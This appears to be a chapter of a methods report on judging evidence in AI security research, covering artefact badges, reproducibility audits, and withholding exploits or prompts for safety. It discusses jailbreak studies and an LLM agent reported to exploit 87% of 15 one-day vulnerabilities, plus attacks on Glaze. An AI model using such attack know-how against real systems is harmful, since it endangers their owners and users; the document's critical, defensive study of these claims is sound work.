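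Printing a count beside each percentage makes errors easier to spot. Evertz and colleagues report that unchecked labels from language models were present in "15.3% (8)" of the 72 papers, but 8 papers would be 11.1%. Their other counts for this pitfall are consistent with 8, so the percentage is wrong. If they had given only the percentage, readers would have inferred that 11 papers were affected.

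### Whether silence should count against a result

How much readers can infer from an omission depends on how common it is among good studies. Some readers treat any omission as a bad sign because they expect authors with a strong result to report everything that supports it. They can be right, but page limits and secrecy also keep good authors from reporting some details.

Suppose half of all security papers on language models are sound. In *Chasing Shadows*, 73.6% of the papers failed to identify their model fully. At that rate, even if every unsound paper had this omission, 47% of the sound ones would have it too. The omission would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.47 and, in this worst case, would lower a reader's confidence in a paper from 50% to 32%. If 80% of unsound papers and 67% of sound ones had the omission, confidence would fall only to 46%.

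Leaving out a detail that almost every study reports can lower confidence sharply. Only 0.4% of the studies that Klemmer and colleagues examined gave no sample size. If unsound studies omit it five times as often as sound ones, its absence lowers confidence that a study is sound from 50% to 17%.

Klemmer and colleagues found some evidence that page limits contribute to incomplete reporting. Longer papers reported more of the 52 items, and papers that used more methods reported fewer, probably because each method got less space. The effect of length was modest and uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.115 on a scale where 1 means that a paper reported everything. The link may also arise because careful authors write longer papers.

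A page limit can explain why a paper omits a questionnaire or a set of prompts, but not why it omits the number of attempts or the model snapshot, since a name like "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125" takes only 18 characters. Similarly, a company may have reasons to hide its prompts or the design of its filter, but those reasons rarely extend to how many runs it made and how many failed.

Incomplete reporting also lowers confidence without implying anything about the authors. If four of ten models are missing from a table, the average could be 54%, whether the authors hid the results, ran out of space or lost a file. Readers should therefore apply the formula for missing rows before considering motives. A good explanation makes it less likely that the missing results are bad, but the results are still unknown.

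Authors can help readers by saying what they didn't do. Of the studies Klemmer and colleagues checked where a pilot study would have applied, 53% did not mention one, and readers can't tell how many of those teams ran one. Klemmer and colleagues recommend stating briefly when a usual step was skipped. A jailbreak paper could say "we tested no other models and discarded no runs". That statement, if true, makes the missing-row calculation unnecessary, and the authors' logs could disprove it if it were false.

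## Publishing code and data, and what conferences require

Readers can check a statement such as "we discarded no runs" only if the authors publish their logs. Code and data can fill many other gaps in a paper. For example, readers can look up the number of attempts per request in the attack script and score the transcripts again. The leading security conferences therefore encourage or require authors to share their artefacts, and have committees that examine them.

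### From submission to badge

At the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), authors submitted their artefacts after the conference accepted their papers, and chose which badges to apply for. At least two anonymous committee members reviewed each artefact. According to IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process*, the evaluators first checked that they could install the artefact and run a small example, and told the authors about anything that blocked them. They then followed the authors' instructions to repeat the experiments. Each experiment could take at most a day. For longer ones, the authors had to design a smaller version and explain why it still supported the paper's analysis.

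USENIX, whose USENIX Security Symposium is another leading conference, awards the same three badges. The middle column follows USENIX's *Badges* page.

| Badge | What the committee confirms | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can retrieve the files from permanent public storage | Whether they run, are correct or come with instructions |
| Functional | The artefact has documentation, contains the key components and runs | Whether the output matches the paper |
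| Reproduced | The committee got the paper's main results with the authors' artefact, within a tolerance | Whether the code is right, and whether the results hold on new data |

The Available badge covers only storage, so an artefact that crashes at once can earn it. The Reproduced badge certifies a rerun of the authors' code. In the earlier example, such a rerun raised a reader's confidence in a claim only from 50% to 54%.

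Neither conference sets a numerical tolerance, and a loose match is easy to get with scaled-down experiments. If a paper reports that a jailbreak works 80% of the time and the committee gets eight successes in ten requests, the rates match, but the confidence interval for the committee's rate runs from 49% to 94%.

A missing Reproduced badge is even weaker evidence, because authors choose whether to apply. In the earlier example, true claims passed a rerun 95% of the time and false ones 80%. If half the authors apply, whether or not their claims are true, then 52.5% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones lack the badge. Its absence lowers a reader's confidence from 50% to only 47%.

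### The 2026 rules

USENIX Security had the stricter rules. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required authors to make their artefacts available at submission, so that reviewers could use them. Every paper also needed an appendix that listed the artefacts or explained why the authors couldn't share them. Acceptable reasons included licences, harm to the people studied, and the danger that attackers would use a method before defences were in place.

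If reviewers rejected the explanation for withholding artefacts, the authors had to share them or the paper would not be published. Authors who had to keep one component secret were still expected to share the rest. For example, USENIX expected source code from authors whose dataset belonged to a company.

| | USENIX Security 2026 | IEEE S&P 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing artefacts | Required at submission, unless reviewers accept a written reason | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |
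| Result of not sharing | Rejection, even after conditional acceptance | No badge |
| Availability check | Mandatory | Optional |
| Functional and Reproduced checks | Optional | Optional |
| Artefacts that will never be public | Can still earn the Functional and Reproduced badges | Not eligible for evaluation |
| Storage | Permanent archive such as Zenodo, not GitHub | Permanent archive such as Zenodo, not GitHub |

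The USENIX timetable limits what the rules can achieve. In the first of the year's two cycles, the committee decided on availability by 13 January 2026, and authors submitted final papers on 15 January. Decisions on the Functional and Reproduced badges came on 11 March. A failed reproduction could therefore deny a paper a badge but couldn't stop it from appearing.

The two conferences also have different rules for private artefacts. A USENIX committee can rerun experiments on a private dataset and catch misreporting that nobody else could, but outsiders have to take its word. IEEE S&P avoids this problem, and may refuse a badge if the public version contains much less than the one its committee evaluated. The IEEE rule is simpler for readers, who can download whatever a badge refers to, but it produces no evidence in some cases where the USENIX rule produces some.

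USENIX also invites papers that verify, refute or refine earlier results, which gives a team whose replication fails somewhere to publish it.

USENIX had an artefact evaluation committee in 2020, before other leading security conferences. Olszewski (2024) dated the committees at ACM CCS to 2023 and NDSS to 2025. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CCS published no badges or reports from its first round, so outsiders can't tell how many authors took part. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, invited the community to reproduce its papers through a reproducibility challenge.

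### An audit of 744 papers

The NeurIPS example comes from Olszewski, Lu and colleagues. Their *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023) audited machine learning papers at four security conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS. The audit covered all 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 that built and trained a machine learning model. Two people reviewed each paper for its description of the method, its data and its code. The team then tried to run all the code it could get. The work took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing.

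About 60% of the papers came without code. The auditors searched the papers, the authors' own sites, and the web, and found one program through a Twitter thread, so they probably missed few released programs. About 1% of the papers still promised code for later or linked to an empty repository, sometimes years after publication.

Of the 298 released artefacts, 56% didn't run. Another 18% ran but lacked arguments, files or outputs needed for a comparison, and 4% gave different results from the paper. Only 59 (20%) came within 5% of the published figure. That is 8% of the 744 papers. The percentages are slightly uncertain because the counts for the four conferences add up to 302 artefacts instead of 298.

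The auditors spent at most an hour setting up and debugging each artefact, so "didn't run" means that a competent stranger couldn't start it in that time. They also stopped training after ten hours, although some models needed months, which could explain some of the differing results. But they kept the most favourable outcome for each artefact. Most of the 92% of papers that they didn't reproduce couldn't be checked this way, and only 11 gave a contradictory result.

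Most failures had mundane causes. The most common was a problem with software packages: authors hadn't stated which version they used, or that version no longer existed. In 2022, some repositories still relied on a release of the TensorFlow library that its developers had abandoned in 2018. In 13% of the artefacts, the instructions consisted of a title or nothing at all. One artefact was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain but printed only "DONE!". Another had more than 70 files, no guidance, and a disabled main program.

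The papers often lacked the details needed to rebuild their methods without the code. Of the 744 papers, 267 didn't describe their hyperparameters and 168 didn't describe the training. About 36% used data that the authors had collected but not released, and 90% of those gave no reason.

In a second audit, the 2025 review already mentioned, Olszewski and colleagues collected 2,009 papers on all security topics published between 2013 and 2023 at four applied security conferences (ACSAC, WiSec, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P). They found artefacts for 579 papers (29%) and got 35% of the artefacts to run, again with a limit of about an hour. Another 11% needed hardware or licences that the team didn't have. Of all the papers collected, 78 (3.9%) had an artefact that ran and was built to reproduce the paper's results. The review set a tolerance of 10% for those results but gives no separate count of how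 many met it.

These figures are rough too. The review's counts of artefacts by conference add up to 548 in one place and 508 in another, not 579, but the trend over time is too strong for these discrepancies to matter. The share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with code that ran rose from under 1% to 21%. Of the 324 machine learning papers, 36% had artefacts and 39% of those ran, similar to the rates in the first audit.

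### Whether committees and rules made a difference

The 2023 audit tested whether papers released code more often after USENIX formed its committee in 2020, and got a p-value of 0.068. Olszewski and colleagues concluded that committees had not significantly affected code availability. The result is inconclusive because the test could hardly have detected an effect. It compared the years before and after 2020 at all four conferences, but three of them had no committee in that period. It also seems to have used one share per year. If so, even if the last three years had had the three highest shares, the p-value would have been about 0.008, because there are only 120 ways to pick three years out of ten. The audit counted results as significant only at 0.005 or lower.

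The audit also found that artefacts that went through the USENIX committee ran more often than those that didn't, but it had too few cases to test the difference. The committee may simply have attracted better artefacts, since authors whose code barely works have little reason to submit it.

The auditors checked the committee's work more directly on papers from 2022. They followed the authors' instructions for 19 badged papers and agreed with the badges of 15 (79%, with an interval from 57% to 91%). The disagreements usually arose because packages had changed or because only the committee could open the data. In one case, the auditors would have given an Available badge that the committee had withheld.

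The 2025 review had a better comparison, because ACSAC and WiSec both formed committees in 2017 while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none. At ACSAC, artefacts that went through the committee ran more often than those that didn't, by between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the interval for this difference was −18 to +27 points. Olszewski and colleagues conclude that ACSAC's committee improved artefacts, but that having a committee isn't enough.

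They suggest that the procedure explains the difference. ACSAC's evaluators spent a month working with the authors, who could fix problems as they came up, whereas WiSec's tried the artefact once and gave a verdict. This is plausible, but the data don't establish that the two committees differed. The effect was about 26 points larger at ACSAC, with a standard error of about 17 (p ≈ 0.12). Even without a committee, 36% of EuroS&P's artefacts ran, compared with 40% at ACSAC and 20% at WiSec.

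The badges predicted fairly well which artefacts still ran. The next table gives the review's results for ACSAC and WiSec papers from 2017 to 2023. A paper can have more than one badge.

| Badge | Ran | Didn't run | Needed unavailable hardware or licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not submitted to the committee | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Available | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Functional | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| Reproduced | 64% | 27% | 9% |

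The Available and Reproduced rows each had only about 20 artefacts. Some badges no longer matched what the reviewers found. One artefact with all three badges contained only supplementary figures, and one with the Available badge was an empty repository. Two others had only the Functional badge although the reviewers could reproduce their results, probably because the authors had never asked for the higher badge.

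Rules that require sharing have a mixed record as well. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, built a program to find links to artefacts and ran it on nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily, but recent policy changes didn't consistently coincide with increases in sharing, though they did coincide with a clear move to stable hosting services. The steady rise also makes it harder to judge a new rule by comparing the years before and after it, because sharing would probably have increased anyway.

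The number of badges can give a different impression. *USENIX Security*, a page of badge statistics, has these counts:

| Year | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced as a share of Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107 | 98 | 65 | 61% |
| 2023 | 138 | 119 | 96 | 70% |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of artefacts with the Reproduced badge rose by half, from 99 to 150, but their share of all artefacts almost halved. USENIX's *Submission instructions* made the availability check mandatory for every paper accepted in 2025 and left the reproduction check optional, so the total now includes artefacts from authors who would previously not have submitted any to the committee.

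A fairer comparison uses only the artefacts whose authors asked for more than the mandatory check. There were 79 Reproduced badges for every 100 Functional ones in 2024 and 74 in 2025, a difference that chance could easily explain. The figure was 86 in April 2026, when only the year's first cycle had finished. These are not pass rates, because the page doesn't count the applications that the committee turned down.

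Available badges rose from 142 to 394, but sharing may have grown less, because many authors were probably already publishing their code without asking a committee to look at it. That would fit the finding of Vansteenhuyse and colleagues that sharing didn't consistently increase when policies changed.

More submissions also mean more work for the evaluators. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that manual checks take too long to keep up, and they studied whether language models could help. If the models can, conferences could make the Functional check mandatory too, and readers would learn far more from it than from the Available badge.

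### What each missing piece prevents

Authors often release only part of an artefact, and readers can't tell which part from an "Available" label. The effect of an omission depends on what the authors left out.

| Missing piece | What a second team can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reproduce the result, or look for errors in the test items | Try the method on new data |
| Training code | Check that the published method produces the released model | Measure the released model's score |
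| Weights | Test the model that the paper describes | Train a similar model, which may behave differently |
| Evaluation scripts | See how the authors calculated the score, or find mistakes in the calculation | Write its own test and compare the results |

Missing data prevent reproduction. One artefact in the 2023 audit had clear instructions for every file but no measurements, and collecting them again required a $1,000 oscilloscope. Releasing raw data isn't always enough. Only 22% of the artefacts specified which items were in the training and test sets. Without that split, the auditors could sometimes get close to the published figure but not reproduce it exactly.

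Training code and weights can partly replace each other. Someone with the weights can confirm a detector's accuracy in minutes. Bollinger and colleagues released trained models along with the training code for their cookie classifier, and Olszewski and colleagues reproduced its results in less than ten minutes. But weights alone don't reveal whether the authors trained once or trained fifty models and kept the best. Training code without weights lets a second team find that out, though the computing time may be prohibitive. Only 17% of the artefacts included a trained model. When weights are missing, authors can also blame the second team's training if a defence fails, as SABRE's developers did.

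Authors tend to neglect evaluation scripts, although a script is often only a few pages of code. In the 2023 audit, 57% of the artefacts produced output that didn't correspond to the claims in the paper. Many were demonstrations that processed a few examples. One team supplied the functions and the data but left the user to write the experiment. In the 2025 review, some artefacts calculated a different measure from the paper, such as accuracy instead of an F1 score, or ran only two of the paper's seven statistical tests.

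To check a claim about an attack or a defence, readers most need the evaluation script. SABRE's faulty line, for example, was in the evaluation code. In a jailbreak study, the script contains the judge, its instructions, the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results, each of which can change the success rate by tens of percentage points. The attack code also matters, since Fang and colleagues rebuilt stronger attacks when they had it. But a team with the transcripts and the judge can recalculate the published rate without running the attack.

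A jailbreak study that tests someone else's model can release its requests and the model's answers, but it has no weights of its own to release. If the authors withhold the requests, a second team will use different ones, and any difference between the two teams' success rates could come from the requests. If they withhold the answers, nobody else can score them with another judge. Authors who can publish only a little should therefore start with the answers and the judge, unless the answers are too dangerous to release.

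### Artefacts that stop working

Even an artefact with the highest badge may not run for the next person who tries it. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested 97 such artefacts from ACSAC and from PETS, a privacy conference, some from 2020 and the others from a recent year. They worked as a later researcher would, using the published documentation, web searches and AI assistants, but did not contact the authors. They generally allowed an hour for each artefact.

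Of the 97 artefacts, 12 had disappeared or lacked essential components, 23 needed hardware or software that many researchers don't have, and 19 failed to run within the hour. The remaining 43, or 44%, ran in time. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article from the team's institute, adds that only 23 of those 43 took less than ten minutes of active effort.

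The committees had run these artefacts, so the 44% success rate doesn't show how many of the badges were wrong. The study also didn't examine whether the papers' claims were true. Leaving out the artefacts that needed special resources raises the success rate to 58%. The rest failed partly because the software around them had changed, and three artefacts that had worked during the evaluation were unusable four months later. A Reproduced badge is therefore best read as a record of what the committee observed at the time.

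Links to code also break. The 2025 review found 56 dead links, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. Recent links aren't necessarily more fragile, since recent papers share code far more often. Chen's audit of exploit research also found expired links.

The ban on GitHub at USENIX and IEEE S&P deals with this, because authors can delete or alter a repository there at any time. An archive such as Zenodo gives each deposit a DOI, a permanent identifier. But some DOIs always lead to the newest version of the files, so a reader might download code that the paper never used. USENIX's *Submission instructions* therefore recommend the DOI of the specific version for artefacts that undergo only the availability check. Naming a model's snapshot serves the same purpose.

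Permanent storage preserves the files but not the software they depend on. Authors can package an artefact with its software environment in a container, a self-contained bundle that runs on other machines, although the 2025 review found several containers that no longer built. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that artefact evaluation has made artefacts better and more available but hasn't yet increased their reuse. They propose letting other researchers update an artefact and link each new version to the published original, which would stay unchanged. Keeping both versions helps researchers find out which one contains the mistake if their results differ.

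Running old research code also has risks that committees don't look for. Rani (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, scanned 1,388 artefacts from the four leading conferences and got 132,431 warnings of possible security problems. Automatic scanners raise many false alarms, so the number of real problems is much smaller. But the 2025 review found an artefact that switched off a protection against memory attacks on the user's computer and left it off, without mentioning this in its instructions. Evaluators should run unfamiliar artefacts on an isolated machine.

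No archive or container can preserve a model that runs only on a company's servers. Once the company withdraws the snapshot, a second team can check only the answers that the authors saved and published.

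## When code, prompts or exploits are withheld for safety

Some authors hold back artefacts on purpose, because the files that let one reader check an attack may let another carry it out. USENIX accepts this as a reason for not sharing an attack until defences are in place. The argument for withholding has three premises:

1. Releasing the material would help people misuse it.
2. Few readers need the material to judge the claim.
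3. Parties whom readers trust can check it instead.

How much withholding code hinders attackers depends on what they already have. Released research code does spread. Of the GitHub repositories Rani examined, 71.1% had at least one fork (a copy that another user makes to work on), though fork counts don't show who copied the code or why. In the *Jailbreak Foundry* experiments, rebuilt attacks were stronger when the original code was available, so releasing code would help an attacker. But attacks rebuilt from the text alone still worked two-thirds of the time, so withholding code gives limited protection once the paper has described the method.

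The second premise is true of most readers, but they rely on the few who do check. Only one person had to open SABRE's code for everyone to learn that the defence didn't work. The second premise also conflicts with the first, because the more a secret prompt contributes to a result, the more it would help an attacker and the more a second team needs it to repeat the result.

The third premise requires a checker with access, skill and the freedom to publish a failed replication, and one party rarely has all three, as the earlier section on independence showed. Offers to share material privately also depend on authors replying to requests, and nearly half of those Raff wrote to never did.

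The case against withholding is that people act on claims nobody can check. Defenders may prepare for the wrong threat, legislators may write rules around a mistaken figure, and users may rely on a protection that doesn't work. Security researchers have long distrusted secrecy for such reasons. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes their widely accepted view that transparency leads to better practices and quicker fixes, but concedes that they may never agree on the right kind of transparency for every system.

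### The one-day exploit study

A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is already public but that the owner of a particular system hasn't yet patched. In April 2024 Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reported that an agent running on GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of such flaws. (This is a different team from the one that rebuilt 30 jailbreaks.)

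The test set contained 15 flaws in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. The agent had a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. Its program was only 91 lines, and its prompt was 1,056 tokens. People judged by hand whether each attack had worked. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%, within five attempts, but only 40% of individual runs succeeded. Without the CVE description, it exploited one of the 15, or 7%. Nine other models and two open-source scanners exploited none.

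The 87% success rate comes from only 15 flaws, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 96%. The uncertainty for one-day flaws in general is wider, because Fang and colleagues left out any flaw they couldn't reproduce, and those may be harder to exploit. The scanners' scores of zero mean little, because the team couldn't run them on several of the flaws and such scanners don't exploit flaws on their own.

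Fang and colleagues showed their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts publicly. The researchers offered the prompts on request and noted that other work in the field also withholds details for ethical reasons.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected within days in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and linked from the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. He argued that the agent, which could search the web, had probably fetched existing exploits instead of working out its own. He couldn't check because the team had released no code, data or model outputs.

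The drop from 87% to 7% is consistent with both sides of the dispute. An agent that needed the description, whether to devise an exploit or to know what to look up, would fail without it. A list of the web pages the agent opened would have distinguished the two explanations, as would a run with web search turned off. Neither would have required publishing the prompt, and OpenAI's request, as the paper describes it, covered only prompts.

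Rohlf's evidence has limits too. Showing that an exploit was public doesn't prove the agent used it. He also gave GPT-4 the bare description of one flaw, and it failed because the description lacked a detail found in the public exploits. But the test covered only that flaw, and he doesn't report giving the model the agent's other tools.

Missing logs also prevent readers from resolving smaller discrepancies. Fang and colleagues state that, without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified 55.6% of the flaws disclosed after its training data ended. There were 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, although 5 out of 9 does.

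The team had faced the same obstacle when reading someone else's work. In their paper, they note that an agent studied by Phuong and colleagues seemed to do much worse than theirs, and complain that the difference is hard to understand because nobody had released the details of that agent. They guess that the prompt was largely responsible. If they are right, withholding their own prompt kept something useful from attackers, but it also left outsiders little chance of reproducing the 87% result.

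### Later tests of the same claim

Later researchers used a different model, agent and set of flaws, so their results don't replicate the study. The closest comparison is CVE-GENIE, a system of several cooperating agents. According to *FORGE* (2026), it reproduced 51% of 841 flaws at $2.77 each. The system's paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), notes that public advisories often contain a working demonstration or the steps of the attack. That makes Rohlf's explanation more plausible, because an agent that looks up a flaw may find most of what it needs to exploit it.

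*CVE-Bench* (2025) comes from the same laboratory as the one-day study, so it isn't an independent check. It tested three agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best result was 25% with descriptions of the flaws and 13% without. Later papers report the 25% result as about 13% (*FORGE*) and 12.5% (*CyberEvolver*, 2026), perhaps because the laboratory revised its results. *CyberEvolver* used a newer version of the benchmark because a later audit, led by the same laboratory, had found problems in the original evaluation. Outsiders could switch to the corrected version because the laboratory had released the benchmark, but they had no files from the one-day study to check or correct.

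These results are compatible with the original result if the 15 flaws were easy, since the agents in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* did well only on simple flaws. The claim that a language model agent can exploit some published flaws is therefore well supported, but the 87% success rate is still one team's figure from 15 selected flaws, and nobody has independently checked it.

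*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still repeats the figure without a caveat and calls the two scanners "commercial", although both are open source. Rohlf had warned that publishing such claims without data would feed a false narrative that AI is dangerous for cybersecurity. AISI's 2026 tests show that newer models can take over a simulated network, so his view of the danger is now out of date. But those tests are not evidence that GPT-4 devised its own exploits in 2024.

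### The Glaze dispute

Glaze, a program from the University of Chicago, slightly alters an artist's images so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. In the paper *Glaze* (2023), over 93% of the artists surveyed judged the protection effective. The developers released the program for free but kept its source code private "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", according to Glaze's website.

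Outsiders could still test the main claim as a forger would, by running the program on images of their choice, training a generator on the results and seeing whether it copied the style. But the secrecy prevented them from confirming that the program matched the paper or from looking for weaknesses in the method itself.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the art-protection tool Glaze through its Windows program because the Glaze team was unable to share its code. They trained generators on protected and unprotected images by ten artists and asked people to compare the outputs. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer the output from protected images half the time. Participants preferred it 30% of the time even when the forger made no attempt to get around Glaze. Glaze's original results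 implied a rate of at most 10%.

The cause was a small difference in the training script. Hönig and colleagues found it because the Glaze team had shared the script from its original evaluation. Glaze protected images far better under that script than under the standard one. Here too, the evaluation script mattered more than the code of the system under test.

When the forger first cleaned the images with widely available software, the median preference rose to about 40%. When the forger could pick the best of four methods for each picture, the copies were indistinguishable from the baseline for most artists. The 40% is the fairer figure, because the baseline allowed only one try. The judges were paid online workers, because most artists the team approached didn't want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' weaknesses.

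The Glaze team first tested this attack with its own reimplementation. In its reply, it confirmed a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2, but complained that the attack often spoiled the images. After Hönig and colleagues sent their code, the team acknowledged that it produced better images, so rebuilding an attack from its description had again understated it. The team had benefited from open code before, when *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a rival attack's released code to show its limits.

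Secrecy slowed outside testing. *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on an attack against Glaze, estimated that treating a larger set of images with the tool would take four to seven months on one graphics card. Its researchers asked the Glaze team for a faster version or a ready-made dataset and got no answer. They then withheld their own code until the team replied, so readers could not check either side's work.

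But secrecy didn't prevent attacks. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and Rieger detected 99.98% of images treated with NightShade, a related tool, and reported that their method also worked against similar tools. According to LightShed's website, the method learned the alterations from treated images that anyone could download. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that Glaze and NightShade had been downloaded almost nine million times in total, so there were plenty of examples to learn from.

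The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish the attack quickly. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, says researchers should delay publishing an attack only when a fix would protect people. Carlini, one of the four people behind the attack on Glaze, argues that a fix wouldn't protect Glaze's users, because a forger can download protected images today and train on them after somebody breaks the protection, and that each week of delay would lead more artists to post images they couldn't take back.

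The Glaze team, which released version 2.1 to resist the new attack, answers that spam filters and antivirus programs are useful without being perfect, and that artists understand they must update. The comparison works for pictures an artist hasn't posted yet but not for those already online, because an antivirus update protects the same computer, while a Glaze update can't change a copy a forger already has. Glaze's website does warn that future methods may expose previously protected art.

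### Between full release and none

Authors who can't publish everything have several ways to publish something.

| Form of release | What an outsider can verify | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted transcripts | The order of events, the number of attempts and the judge's verdicts | The contents of the cuts |
| Access on request | Everything, if the authors agree | That the authors also admit critics |
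| Check by a trusted institute | That a second party got the result | The institute's work, where it can't publish details |
| Delay until a patch exists | Everything, but only later | The whole claim, in the meantime |
| Hash commitment | That the authors had a certain file by a certain date | That the file's contents are true |

Redaction works best when authors mark each cut, as METR and Redwood did in their 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack. Transcripts of the one-day study with the prompt blacked out would have answered Rohlf. Even a short omission can prevent replication. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) gives the CVE numbers of flaws used in its tests but describes the model only as "a publicly available open-weight LLM published in 2025". Another team could set up machines with those flaws and try a different model, but a failure would be only weak evidence against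 the original result.

*ExploitGym* is an example of restricted access in 2026. Its main experiments ran under programmes that give approved researchers models with the safeguards turned off. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 test cases and GPT-5.5 for 120. Anyone can run the containerised test environments, but only researchers whom Anthropic and OpenAI admit can repeat those two counts. Publishing how many requests each company has granted and refused would help readers see whether critics are admitted.

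An institute can check dangerous material and publish the outcome without the details, as AISI did with Zero Energy. Such a report deserves more trust when the institute describes its method and its mistakes, such as the misconfigured router.

Delaying release suits flaws that developers can fix. Carlini gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that let people extract ChatGPT's training data. EchoLeak was likewise made public in 2025 after Microsoft had fixed it. Once a patch exists, outsiders can also run the attack on the patched system for comparison, so the evidence may end up as strong as it would have been with immediate release.

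A patch doesn't protect anyone until it reaches users, and attackers can study the repair in the meantime. For a 2026 study, Anthropic used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, all of which had already shipped in Firefox 148 and 149. The median wait before a fix reached users in a release was 19 days, which Anthropic calls fast by industry standards. An AI laboratory can report what its models can do without exposing anyone by studying flaws whose fixes have already shipped. For flaws that its models have only just found, it may be able to publish only how many there are.

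Hash commitments can make such a number easier to check later. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same one. A team writes a report $m$ on the flaw, joins it to a long random number $r$, and publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two. After the patch, the team releases $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute $c$. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, somebody who suspected that the report was one of a thousand possible sentences could hash all thousand and compare.

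If the team posted the string on 1 March somewhere it couldn't backdate, it had that exact report by then. But the report could still be wrong, and the string doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw. A team could also publish many hashes and open only the flattering ones. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 hashes and opens 40, of which 36 describe real flaws. The success rate among the opened hashes is 90%, but by the formula for missing rows, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. The laboratory can prevent this by setting a date for opening every hash and letting readers count any left unopened as failures.

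Researchers can also publish hashes of evidence other than flaws. If Fang and colleagues had published a hash of their transcripts in 2024, they could release the files later and readers could check that nobody had edited them since.

### How far to believe a claim without its evidence

A good reason for withholding details excuses the authors, but it doesn't make the published evidence better at separating true claims from false ones. In the first section's example, a pass raised a reader's belief from 50% to 80% with full reporting, but only to 57% without it. Suppose papers with false claims are twice as likely as papers with true ones to withhold these details without explanation. Unexplained withholding then halves the odds that the claim is true, which lowers the reader's belief to 40%. A convincing reason that applies equally to true and false claims removes that penalty and returns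 the reader's belief to 57%. Reaching 80% requires a check by someone who has seen the withheld material.

Readers should also check whether the safety reason applies to each withheld item. Danger can justify withholding a prompt or an exploit, but seldom the number of attempts or the rule for judging success. The reason can also stop applying, for example once users have installed the patch or every newer model can do what the old one did.

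How people should act on an unverified claim depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company that read the one-day study in 2024 had good reason to install patches sooner, whether the true figure was 87% or 25%, because people exploit published flaws without AI too. A law restricting the release of AI models would have needed firmer evidence than 15 cases that nobody else could examine. Because a protective tool such as Glaze may fail, an artist who would be harmed by imitation should decide whether to post a picture as if the tool weren't there.

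## Grading the strength of evidence across publications

A company choosing a defence, or a legislator reading about AI-run intrusions, has to compare claims from publications that differ in method, detail and independence. Medicine has the most developed procedure for this. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates the certainty of the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) write in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* that more than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it.

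### How GRADE works

A GRADE rating reflects how confident readers can be that the estimate for one outcome is close to the true value. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts with a rating of high. Evidence from other studies starts at low, because the patients who got the treatment may have differed from the rest beforehand.

Graders then look for five reasons to lower the rating: bias in the design or conduct of the studies, unexplained disagreement between them, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, too few patients, and unpublished results. Each reason usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if the problem is very serious. Three things can raise a rating, mostly for studies without randomisation: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and signs that any remaining bias would have worked against the finding.

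Schünemann and colleagues give the example of compression stockings on long flights. In nine trials, stockings reduced symptomless blood clots from an assumed 10 per 1,000 passengers to about 1, and this finding has a high rating. Six of the trials also found that stockings greatly reduced swelling, but that finding has a low rating because the swelling scale had not been validated and the assessors were not blinded to who had worn stockings.

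### What carries over to AI security

Each reason for lowering a rating has a counterpart in AI security.

| Reason | Example from medicine | Example from AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Assessors know who had the treatment | A judge counts refusals as successes |
| Inconsistency | Trials give very different results for no known reason | Two teams get different success rates on the same snapshot |
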